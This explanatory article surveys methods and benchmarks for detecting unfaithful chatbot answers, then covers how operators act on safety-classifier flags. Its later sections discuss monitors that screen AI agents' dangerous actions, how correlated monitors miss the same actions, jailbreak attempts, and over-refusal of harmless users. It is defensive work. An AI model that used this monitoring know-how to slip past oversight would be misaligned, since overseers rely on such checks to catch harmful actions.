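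A judge may detect errors more accurately when given examples. Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge shows the judge other summaries of the same article, in which people have already marked the errors. This raised the best balanced accuracy on a difficult benchmark from 68.8% to 84.0%. The method suits a leaderboard on which hundreds of models summarize the same articles, but an operator whose users upload new documents has no marked summaries of them to give the judge.

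Judges are expensive compared with small detectors. *MiniCheck*'s best model was nearly as accurate as GPT-4 and ran the test for $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Those are 2024 prices, and the difference depends on the judge.

### Taggers that mark unsupported words

A tagger reads the source and the answer in one pass and gives each token in the answer a probability of being unsupported. In the Moon answer, the words about Armstrong and Aldrin might score below 0.1 and the words "Michael Collins stayed in orbit" above 0.7. The tagger joins neighbouring tokens above the threshold into a span, so the operator can see which words were flagged as unsupported. The tagger doesn't need to separate claims from the answer, and it can use both passages at once.

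LettuceDetect is a tagger trained on RAGTruth. It needs training data in which people have marked individual words, which takes much more work than labelling whole answers. Annotators may also mark different words for the same error. In the summary that attributed José Aldo's eighth title defence to Conor McGregor, they could mark the name, the number or the whole phrase.

An error may also be a missing word, which a tagger cannot mark. If the source says that most programmes require 6.5 and the answer says that programmes require 6.5, every word in the answer comes from the source, but the answer has dropped "most". A tagger could mark "programmes require" instead, but it would have to learn to do so from annotators who marked such errors that way.

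Training a detector can also fail. Mulakkayala and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 to list the unsupported spans in an answer, five times at each of two model sizes. One run at each size failed to produce usable results. For the smaller model, the training loss was much the same as in successful runs, so a developer who checked only the loss wouldn't have noticed the failure.

### Agreement between repeated samples

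If a chatbot is making something up, it may make up something different each time. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, both introduced in 2023, use this idea to find errors without comparing the answer with a source. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, write the general form as the average similarity between K sampled answers y₁ to y_K:

agreement = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ sim(yᵢ, yⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs. Ten samples make 45 pairs. SelfCheckGPT uses entailment to compare the content of the answers instead of their wording.

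Semantic entropy groups samples that mean the same thing, which usually means that each entails the other. If a share pₖ of the samples falls into group k, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose the chatbot says in eight of ten samples that Aldrin followed after 19 minutes, and in the other two that he followed after 40. The entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or 0.50. It can range from 0, when all ten samples agree, to 2.30, when all ten differ. The detector flags answers with high entropy.

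A method that looks for support in other samples would probably miss the unfaithful mention of Collins. The chatbot learned in training that he stayed in orbit, so it may well mention him in nearly every sample. If only three of ten samples mention the two and a half hours, because the others give the landing date instead, the method may treat that faithful detail as invented.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied mistakes that a model repeats every time. They asked models trivia and science questions without giving them a source text, then sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all the samples agreed with the model's original wrong answer. With Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for other errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. This result almost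 follows from the definition, because semantic entropy is zero when all the samples agree.

Larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied between samples, but they made about as many self-consistent mistakes as smaller models, or even more. If this also holds when a model works from a source, methods based on agreement will catch a shrinking share of errors as models improve. This pattern is plausible for details like Collins, because larger models remember more, but Tan and colleagues didn't test it.

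### Signals from inside the model

The simplest internal signal is how probable the model considered its own words. For an answer with T tokens, Zeng and colleagues give the average

U = −(1/T) Σ ln p(yₜ)

where p(yₜ) is the probability the model gave to token t after reading the prompt and the answer so far. A high U means that the model was unsure, but it may only have been unsure which of several good phrasings to use. A model that knows the crew of Apollo 11 would give "Collins" a high probability after "Michael", so U would not reveal him.

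Other methods try to measure where a statement came from. ReDeEP, from 2024, and the more recent LUMINA compare how much the model relied on the source with how much it relied on stored knowledge as it wrote. They might catch Collins because the model recalled him from memory, which is also why a judge misses him. But they could miss IBM's Warhol example, in which the model copied the wrong date from the source. A model also needs stored knowledge to paraphrase or interpret a source correctly, so relying heavily on that knowledge doesn't prove that an answer is unfaithful.

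A probe learns the difference from labelled examples instead. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, attach a small network f to a middle layer of the language model. It reads the activations hₜ at each token and calculates the probability that the token is unsupported:

p̂ₜ = σ(f(hₜ))

The probe works like a tagger but runs while the model is still writing. Ridder and colleagues also train the language model along with the probe, adding the probe's errors to the usual training objective, so the model learns to represent supported and unsupported text differently. This raised the detection AUROC from 0.789 to 0.896 for Llama-2-7B.

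Their training data uses only facts from after May 23, 2024, which the models couldn't have learned in training. This makes the labels clearer, because a correct answer must have come from the source. But it also means the data contains no examples like Collins, where the model adds something true from memory. Ridder and colleagues report that the method also works on other datasets, but an operator who cares about such additions should test for them separately.

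A probe can miss errors that its model makes consistently. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.79 for self-consistent errors, which the model repeated across samples. Adding a second probe, trained on another model's activations as it processed the same answers, raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors to 0.87. Different models seldom repeat the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one.

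A probe on a second model can provide most of the gain from combining two models' probes. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Qwen itself had an AUROC of 0.825, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B had 0.874, and the two combined had 0.879. Running a 70-billion-parameter model over every answer takes more compute than probing the model that wrote it, but it also works for a chatbot whose weights are secret, because the second model only has to read the text.

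### Turning sentence scores into a verdict

When a method scores sentences or claims separately, the operator must decide when to flag the whole answer. The strictest rule flags an answer if any of its sentences is flagged. This follows from the usual definition, under which one unfaithful sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful, but it also means that a single false positive is enough to flag a faithful answer. A detector with an independent 3% chance of flagging each faithful sentence will flag 46% of faithful 20-sentence answers (1 − 0.97²⁰).

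To bring this down to 5%, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.26% per sentence.

The table compares the strictest-sentence rule with three alternatives, assuming 20-sentence answers and a detector that catches 80% of unfaithful sentences. In the last row, a second detector rechecks every flagged sentence and confirms 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones.

| Rule for flagging the answer | Faithful answers flagged | Answers with one unfaithful sentence flagged |
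|---|---|---|
| At least one flagged sentence | 46% | 89% |
| At least two flagged sentences | 12% | 37% |
| Fewer than 90% of sentences pass | 2% | 9% |
| At least one flag confirmed by a second detector | 6% | 74% |

The averaging rule in the third row rarely flags a faithful answer, but it misses nine out of ten answers with a single error. It also becomes more lenient as answers get longer, because one flagged sentence out of three lowers the share that pass to 67%, while one out of 20 lowers it only to 95%. Requiring two flags has a similar weakness, since most answers with one error don't have another. A second check does much better in this calculation, but Karne's pairs of classifiers showed that it helps little when both make the same mistakes, so the second detector should use a different method. An entailment model could flag the sentence about Collins, and a judge that reads both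 passages together could clear the one about Aldrin, though it might also clear the one about Collins.

False flags on individual claims add up across an answer. The claim checker that Mulakkayala and colleagues used had an AUROC of 0.88. At a threshold of 0.50, it caught 86% of unsupported claims, but 60% of the claims it flagged were in fact supported. Their figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 27% of supported claims. With an average of 8.7 claims per answer, about 94% of faithful answers would contain at least one false flag if errors were independent. The system actually altered 83.5% of the faithful answers it processed. Another detector had already flagged these answers by mistake, so they may have been unusually difficult.

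People who label whole answers may not apply the strictest-sentence rule either. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge each sentence in summaries that people had labelled as a whole. If one of three sentences is unfaithful, as in the Moon answer, the summary scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under the average. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels followed the average more closely than the strict score for all five judges. On the other two, this held for three of the five.

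Judging errors could produce the same pattern, because one wrong verdict changes a strict score more than an average. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the judges with human labels for 492 sentences and calculated that the judges' error rates were too low to explain the result. They also reread sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries labelled faithful. Between 50% and 89% of these sentences were unfaithful, depending on the benchmark. A developer who chooses the rule that best matches such labels may therefore end up with averaging, even if the operator wants to catch every unsupported sentence.

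Length complicates comparisons between chatbots too. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had a system answer 50 questions briefly, normally and in detail, and GPT-5.1 judged the answers' faithfulness. The short answers had the best raw scores, but after a statistical adjustment for length, the detailed answers scored highest, at 0.824 against 0.714 for the short ones. The adjustment is hard to interpret because the instructions largely determined the length. Even so, an operator who compares two chatbots by the share of answers flagged may mostly be measuring which one writes less.

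## Testing an unfaithfulness detector

A detector's score can vary widely from one test to another. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same small language model, Mistral 7B, on three collections of answers and tested it on held-out answers from each. The collections differed mainly in where the errors in the answers came from. The detector's F1 was 0.996 on the first collection, 0.671 on the second and 0.663 on the third.

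### Errors written to order

The near-perfect score comes from HaluEval, a 2023 collection of questions with short source passages. Its makers asked GPT-3.5 to write the unfaithful answers, which saved the work of searching for errors. The other two collections, RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, contain answers that chatbots wrote while trying to get them right, and people then looked for the errors. Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ for their study.

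The table gives F1 with unfaithful answers as the positive class. The last row is calculated from the share of unfaithful answers in each test.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| LLM judge shown three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.692 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |
| Flagging every answer | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

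The judge and this version of SelfCheckGPT both ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the detectors used models from 2023 and 2024, so the table is better evidence about the tests than about what current detectors can do.

The fine-tuned detector beats the judge by 17 points on HaluEval, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would choose it, but the judge is slightly ahead on TRIVIA+. SelfCheckGPT does about as well as the others on TRIVIA+, but on RAGTruth it does hardly better than flagging every answer. Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned detector to maximize F1 on the test answers, so both would probably do somewhat worse on new answers.

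The fine-tuned detector may have learned to recognize the style of answers that GPT-3.5 was prompted to get wrong. When Chen and colleagues plotted an entailment model's internal representations of the answers, HaluEval's unfaithful answers formed a separate group, while the natural errors in the other two collections lay among the faithful answers. A tester can check for this shortcut by training a second copy of the detector without the sources. If the copy still does well, the test doesn't measure whether a detector can compare an answer with its source.

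Test sets with deliberately written errors can also have wrong labels. A model asked to write an unfaithful answer may write a faithful one instead, and answers labeled faithful may contain errors that nobody checked for.

### How TRIVIA+ was built and labelled

Chen and colleagues took questions and sources from five public datasets, which cover trivia, web searches, Wikipedia articles, medical documents about COVID-19 and reasoning about a paragraph. They first had a large commercial model from 2024, which they can't name for legal reasons, answer the questions. They kept only the questions where its answer shared almost no words with the reference answer, because such answers are more likely to be wrong. Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B then answered the same questions. This produced 3,224 answers, of which 35% were unfaithful.

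This selection finds more errors without changing any answer, but it could favour blatant errors over subtle ones that keep most of the right words. Chen and colleagues compared two levels of word overlap and found that AUROC differed by at most 0.05. But both levels were below their cutoff of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the comparison can't show how detectors would do on answers with more overlap.

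Eighteen annotators labelled every sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Supplementary remarks, such as "this is based on the article", count as faithful. The annotators could look up general terms but not facts about particular people, events or dates. An answer that calls Docter Pixar's chief creative officer is therefore unfaithful if the article mentions only "Docter". The earlier answer about Michael Collins is unfaithful by the same rule.

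Chen and colleagues then applied the strictest rule to whole answers, under which one unsupported sentence makes the answer unfaithful. For example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg with two supported sentences counts as unfaithful because a third gives a casualty figure that the source doesn't mention.

The work was hard even after two rounds of training. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their errors had been independent, two who agreed would have been right at least 92% of the time:

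0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 0.92

They therefore probably made some of the same mistakes, perhaps because certain long passages misled everyone.

Chen and colleagues collected several votes on each answer to reduce these errors. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each answer, two more joined if they disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. The team then removed the least accurate annotators and had three people label each remaining answer. For answers with three votes, the kappa was 0.46.

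Some of the detectors' apparent errors on TRIVIA+ are therefore likely to be errors in the labels, so the gap between the fine-tuned detector's scores on HaluEval and TRIVIA+ probably overstates how much worse it performs on TRIVIA+.

### What the judge's score on RAGTruth means

On RAGTruth, the LLM judge had a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.86. It caught 86% of the unfaithful answers, but about half of its flags were false. With its accuracy of 0.806, these figures are enough to reconstruct what happens to 1,000 answers:

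| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 156 | 26 (misses) | 182 |
| Faithful | 168 (false positives) | 650 | 818 |
| Total | 324 | 676 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is about 20%. A service that showed a warning on every flagged answer would warn users about a third of its answers, and half of those warnings would be wrong.

The fine-tuned detector had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.70. Its F1 was higher than the judge's, but it missed 30% of the unfaithful answers, about twice the judge's share. Which of the two is better depends on how serious each kind of error is.

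F1 is also misleading for comparing results from different tests. The judge's F1 was higher on TRIVIA+ than on RAGTruth, even though its recall was lower (82% versus 86%) and its false-positive rate was higher (about 29% versus 20%). F1 was higher only because unfaithful answers were about twice as common in TRIVIA+.

### Long sources

Most tests use short sources. The longest source among RAGTruth's questions has about 2,800 characters, roughly a page of text. The sources in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters and go up to 94,000. Chen and colleagues report F1 separately for three ranges of length:

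| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000–5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| LLM judge shown three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

Every detector did worst on the long sources, but part of the decline comes from the smaller share of unfaithful answers among them. In TRIVIA+, 40% of the answers with short sources are unfaithful, compared with 28% of those with long sources, and a lower base rate reduces precision and therefore F1. If the judge had the same recall (82%) and false-positive rate (29%) at every length, its F1 would still fall from about 0.73 to 0.64. That is almost exactly the decline in the table, so long sources may not have made the judge any less accurate.

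The same calculation for the fine-tuned detector predicts a drop of about 0.09, but its F1 fell by 0.22. SelfCheckGPT's fell by 0.23. These two probably do get worse with length. Training may be one reason for the fine-tuned detector's decline, since Chen and colleagues had to leave out the longest 16% of its training examples. The mix of topics may also change with length, and the share of unfaithful answers varies by topic, from 14% for the COVID-19 documents to 50% for the paragraph-reasoning questions.

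Some detectors can't process long sources. ReDeEP, which uses a language model's internal signals, has to store how strongly every token attends to every other token, so doubling the length quadruples the memory it needs. On a graphics card with 95 GB of memory, it couldn't process 14% of the TRIVIA+ test answers with a 7-billion-parameter model and 22% with a 13-billion-parameter one. Chen and colleagues gave those answers a neutral score of 0.5. ReDeEP's F1 was about 0.53, barely above the 0.51 for flagging every answer.

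### Test labels from an LLM judge

Labelling long answers by hand is slow, so testers sometimes use a language model instead. Chen and colleagues measured how this affects the results by testing the same detectors on TRIVIA+ twice, once with human labels and once with labels from an LLM judge.

| Detector | F1, human labels | F1, LLM-made labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge shown three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 |
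| LLM judge with an optimized prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.708 |

The LLM-made labels matched the human ones for 74.9% of the answers. The plain LLM judge had exactly this accuracy in the main test, so it was probably the source of the labels. The first two detectors in the table are the same kind of judge with a different prompt. Their scores of over 0.9 mostly show that a model's verdicts tend to match labels made by the same model. When the judge wrongly accepts an unsupported claim, the label contains the same mistake, and the test counts the verdict as correct.

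Random label errors instead make a detector look worse. When Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the F1 of the judge with three examples fell to 0.613. A tester who assumes that all label errors have this effect could badly overestimate a detector tested on labels from a model.

Taking the labels from a different company's model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Mulakkayala and colleagues had judges from three model families assess 916 RAGTruth answers that the team's detector had already flagged. Agreement with the human labels was weak for Qwen (a kappa of 0.32) and Llama (0.20), and almost absent for Gemma (0.03), which labelled more than 94% of the answers unfaithful. Ordinary answers would probably have caused less disagreement.

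LLM-made labels seem to do less harm in training than in testing. The fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.643 when trained on LLM-made labels and 0.663 when trained on human labels, and both versions were tested on human labels. A developer with a small budget for annotators should probably spend it on the test set first.

### Tests made of hard cases

A test that uses natural errors and careful human labels can still mislead if the tester selects cases by how difficult they are for detectors. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had ten language models summarize the same passages and ran five popular detectors on the summaries. They kept the passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, reasoning that obvious errors don't need an expert's time. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in the subject, then labelled 660 summaries. The 12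 detectors tested had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%.

Selecting for disagreement produces such results almost automatically. Suppose two detectors each classify 90% of all summaries correctly. Whenever they disagree, exactly one is right. On a test made up only of summaries on which they disagree, their accuracies add up to 100%, so the two detectors would average 50%.

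The selection of passages doesn't fully explain the low scores. The five detectors that Bao and colleagues used to choose the passages averaged 51.5% balanced accuracy, and the other seven averaged 53.7%. Some of those seven are closely related to the five, such as other versions of Vectara's HHEM, and may make the same errors. But the three MiniCheck models, which are less closely related, scored only 50.5% to 55.0%. People also found the summaries hard to judge. When annotators first worked independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, and it became good only after they discussed their differences.

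Tamber and colleagues tested several detectors on FaithBench and on three collections not filtered this way. The table shows their balanced accuracy on whole summaries, in percent.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |

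GPT-4o scored about 20 points lower on FaithBench than on the other collections. Bao and colleagues warn that their results hold only for difficult cases like those in FaithBench. A low FaithBench score is therefore a poor estimate of how a detector will do on ordinary summaries, but the collection is useful for finding what detectors still get wrong.

The treatment of borderline cases also affects a detector's measured accuracy. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56.3% in Bao and colleagues' test and 62.5% in Tamber and colleagues', with essentially the same prompt. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that any annotator had chosen and counted "questionable" summaries as unfaithful. Tamber and colleagues used the majority label and left out questionable summaries, along with those whose additions were true and harmless. These choices probably account for much of the difference,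 although FaithBench had also grown a little between the two tests.

### Examples with human labels

FaithJudge, a method by Tamber and colleagues, did much better on FaithBench. It shows a judge model other summaries of the same article with the errors marked. With o3-mini as the judge and nine marked summaries per article, it missed 74 of 396 clearly unfaithful summaries (19%) and flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones (13%). About 92% of all its flags were correct, partly because two thirds of the summaries were unfaithful. If 6% of the summaries were unfaithful and the error rates stayed the same, only 28% of the flags would be correct.

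Part of FaithJudge's advantage may come from different models making the same errors. If two models misread the same sentence in an article, the judge can recognize the error in one summary because it has seen it marked in the other. Its recall rose as the number of marked summaries increased, which fits this explanation. But recall would also rise if the examples taught the judge a stricter standard. On RAGTruth's questions, the examples raised balanced accuracy only from 81.6% to 85.4%.

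FaithJudge is more useful for comparing chatbots. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten chatbots, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the human annotators, while Vectara's older leaderboard ordered 16 differently.

Examples from other sources are easier to get. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) wrote one set of nine worked examples and used it for 12 general language models, and all but one improved. Chen and colleagues gave their judge three examples, which made no difference on TRIVIA+. A developer should therefore test whether examples help before paying for the longer prompt.

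### Mistakes and ambiguity in human labels

Seo and colleagues also checked the labels themselves. They drew 1,749 claims and source documents from 14 public datasets, half of them labelled as supported, and looked for doubtful labels in three steps:

1. Four language models judged every claim and explained their verdicts. For 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Three further LLM judges checked whether the dissenting explanation was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 claims.
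3. Two of the researchers read each of these claims and decided whether the label or the model was wrong.

The label was wrong for 117 claims, the model was wrong for 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a news report mentioned "United" and the claim mentioned the "Red Devils", so the verdict depends on whether the annotator knows that both names mean Manchester United.

Together, the wrong and ambiguous labels make up 16% of the sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the full datasets, because they removed many claims before the check. They also didn't read the claims where the models agreed with the label, so they may have missed some errors.

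Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed how the detectors ranked. The table gives macro F1, which is calculated by treating each class in turn as the positive one and averaging the resulting F1 scores.

| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
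| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |

With the corrected labels, a small specialized model was four points behind o1, a much larger reasoning model, though someone using the original labels might have concluded that the small model could beat it.

The correction may also have been somewhat unfair to MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues used general language models to select which labels to check, so the check removed cases where such models tend to disagree with the label. It missed cases where only MiniCheck disagreed, even if MiniCheck was right. They left the four models that had judged the claims out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may have similar biases. On the ambiguous claims, o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4 against the original labels, which is far below guessing and mostly reflects how those claims were selected.

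Checking where a strong model's output differs from the label is still a good way to find wrong labels, as long as people make the final decision. Guo and colleagues reread cases in which Jev contradicted the label with high confidence and found defects in three benchmarks covering sycophancy and prompt injection.

### Results for newer models

Most of these detectors are at least a year old, but tests have begun to include newer models. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

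Jev and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 were still far from perfect at detecting unsupported claims, but their results are hard to compare with each other or with older results because the tests and measures differ. To find out whether a new detector is good enough for a particular chatbot, a developer will usually have to test it on that chatbot's answers.

### A test for one's own detector

The following procedure avoids most of these problems. The numbers assume that about 10% of the chatbot's answers are unfaithful.

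1. Draw 1,000 answers at random from the chatbot's real traffic and save each one with the exact source text that the chatbot received. Don't ask a model to write errors, and don't let a detector choose the answers.
2. Write down what counts as unfaithful before anyone starts labelling. The rule should cover true additions from outside the source, advice, rounded numbers and statements such as "I don't have that information".
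3. Have two people label each answer independently, and add a third and fourth when they disagree. Keep all the votes and allow the label "ambiguous". Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes per claim, so even short answers would take two people more than 130 hours in total.
4. Use 300 of the answers to choose the threshold and the other 700 to measure the errors. If the developer trains the detector, repeat the training several times. Mulakkayala and colleagues' best run suggested a good result for their larger detector, but over the usable runs its average lead over the smaller one was only four points and could have been due to chance.
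5. Compare the detector with flagging every answer and with a plain LLM judge.
6. Reread the answers on which the detector and the label disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree. Rereading only the disagreements would favour the detector, because every corrected label could only raise its score.
7. Report results separately for short, medium and long sources, using recall and the false-positive rate instead of F1. The 700 answers contain only about 70 unfaithful ones, or 23 for each length. A measured recall of 80% for one length would be uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way, so a chatbot that mostly handles long documents needs more long examples.
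8. State the share of unfaithful answers that the detector misses and the share of faithful answers that it flags, both at the threshold the service will use. For all 700 answers together, a recall of 80% would be uncertain by about nine points and a false-positive rate of 10% by about two.

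## What to do when a classifier flags something

A student who asks a harmless question about snake venom may set off a biology classifier. If the service then switches to a less capable model, she gets a weaker answer. If it refuses, she gets no answer, and if it closes her account, she can't ask anything else. An operator can therefore reduce the harm from false positives by choosing a milder action, without changing the classifier, although milder actions usually stop less misuse.

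### Five possible actions

| Action | After a false positive | After a correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The user sees a needless notice | The user still gets the text |
| Fallback | The user gets a weaker answer | The user gets only what the weaker model can provide |
| Refusal | The user gets no answer | The user gets no answer but can try again |
| Human review | The user may have to wait, and someone reads a harmless conversation | A reviewer can stop the text, if one is available in time |
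| Closing the account | The user loses the service | The user needs another account to try again |

A warning suits an unfaithful answer, because the reader presumably wants to know about the error, but it won't stop someone who wants instructions for a weapon.

A fallback protects people only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic sends flagged biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5 because it judges that Opus 5 can't help an attacker as much. Safeguards also make the model less useful to other users. Anthropic's tests partly show this effect, since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Chance may explain part of the gap, but Anthropic says the safeguards' interventions probably lowered Fable's results.

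Developers who use a model through its API can build their own fallback. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* recommends that an application detect a block, retry automatically with the older Sonnet 4, and log the incident so the developer can look for patterns in the false positives.

Human review works only if somebody does it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested classifiers that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. GPT-5.5 gave the verdict "review" for 47 of 560 actions that it should have blocked, which catches them only if a reviewer is on duty. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether "review" counted as a catch or a miss. When harm is rare, reviewers also spend most of their time on false positives, and they have to read private conversations. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards,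 which the company planned to introduce from autumn 2026, business customers keep the data on their own cloud infrastructure and by default do any human review themselves.

Timing also limits which actions an operator can take. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, OpenAI sometimes runs its slower reasoning classifier asynchronously so that users don't have to wait. If the verdict arrives after the user has read the answer, the operator can no longer refuse the request but can still act against the account.

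### Matching the action to the probability of harm

The cost rule for setting a threshold can be extended to several actions. Suppose that answering a harmful request does 100 units of harm, and that three actions have these invented costs and benefits:

| Action | Cost if the request is harmless | Harm prevented if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 2 | 80 |
| Refusal | 10 | 100 |
| Closing the account | 1,000 | 400 |

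Closing the account prevents more than 100 units because it also stops later requests. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful. Moving to a stricter action is worthwhile if

p > extra cost / (extra cost + extra harm prevented)

Falling back to the weaker model is better than doing nothing when p, the probability of harm, is above 2/(2 + 80), or 2.4%. Refusing is better than falling back when p is above 8/(8 + 20), or 29%, and closing the account is better than refusing when p is above 990/(990 + 300), or 77%. The system should therefore send a request with a 10% probability of harm to the weaker model and refuse one with a 50% probability. Poorly calibrated scores would put these boundaries in the wrong places.

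Operators can wait for several flags before they act against an account. Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the company removes users who consistently try to jailbreak Claude. But relying only on the number of flags could penalize harmless users. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of requests and its errors are independent, a harmless user who sends 100 requests has an 8% chance of at least three flags. A toxicologist's chance would be much higher, because the same subject keeps setting off the classifier. Repeated rewording is better evidence of bad intent, but it is still ambiguous because Anthropic advises developers to rephrase requests that unnecessarily touch on biology.

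### Two classifiers that each miss 20%

An operator can also run a second classifier before acting. The combined error rates depend on whether the operator acts on one flag or requires both, and on how often the two classifiers make the same mistakes.

| Rule | Harmful requests missed, independent errors | Harmful requests missed, identical errors | Harmless requests flagged, independent errors | Harmless requests flagged, identical errors |
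|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Either may flag | 4% | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| Both must flag | 36% | 20% | 0.01% | 1% |

If the errors are independent, the second classifier misses 20% of the 20% that got past the first, which leaves 4%, but the false positives nearly double. If both classifiers miss the same requests, the second catches none of the requests that the first missed. Karne's pairs of classifiers did little better than the best single one when their combined false-positive rate had to stay the same.

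Most pairs fall between these extremes. Let φ be the correlation between the two classifiers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they coincide. The share of harmful requests that both miss is then

0.2² + φ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16φ

### Do layers multiply their protection?

In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) present HALO, a system for keeping unfaithful text away from users of business software. Its six layers answer from approved documents, restrict what the software can do, verify the output, abstain when the evidence is weak, record every step, and monitor quality over time. The researchers write that the share of errors that escape is the product of the layers' miss rates. Six independent layers that each missed 20% of errors would let through about one in 16,000.

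The error rates of HALO's layers can't be multiplied in this way, because several of the layers aren't independent checks. Răduță and colleagues acknowledge that the record of every step doesn't prevent errors, though it helps people investigate them afterwards. Abstention relies largely on the verification scores, so if verification wrongly gives an unfaithful answer a high score, the system is unlikely to abstain. The paper illustrates HALO with a fictional insurer and doesn't measure how often the layers miss the same errors.

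A language model checking another model's answer may share its blind spots, so Răduță and colleagues add checks that don't use a language model. For an invoice, the system searches the source for the extracted amount, looks for a label such as "Amount Due" nearby, and checks whether the items add up to the total.

Yang's results suggest that mixing methods this way is sensible. Yang compared four LLM judges with a set of 174 fixed rules that search an agent's proposed action for dangerous patterns. The table shows how often both members of a pair missed an action they should have blocked, where a "review" verdict counts as a catch.

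| Pair | Misses of each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and an LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges together let through almost five times as many dangerous actions as we would expect from multiplying their miss rates, while the rules and the judge together let through close to the expected number. When "review" counted as a miss, the median φ was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.01 for the rules paired with a judge. With a φ of 0.43, two classifiers that each miss 20% would together miss about 11%.

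Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(share that all layers miss) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. For the two judges in the table, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2.

The rules may do worse in a new setting than they did here, because their developers had tuned them on one of the three test collections and added missing rules after testing on another. On the third, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions. In a further test, on another team's collection, every classifier missed most cases. The rules' misses and a judge's were only partly independent there, with an overlap about halfway between complete overlap and what chance would produce. None of the tests included an attacker who adapted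 to the classifiers. The tests also concerned agents' actions, so they are only indirect evidence about unfaithful answers.

A classifier's accuracy by itself is a poor guide to how much it will add to other classifiers. Extra rules for cloud software cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, but it caught two or three that each group of judges had missed. A developer who wants to add a classifier should therefore test it on what the existing ones miss.

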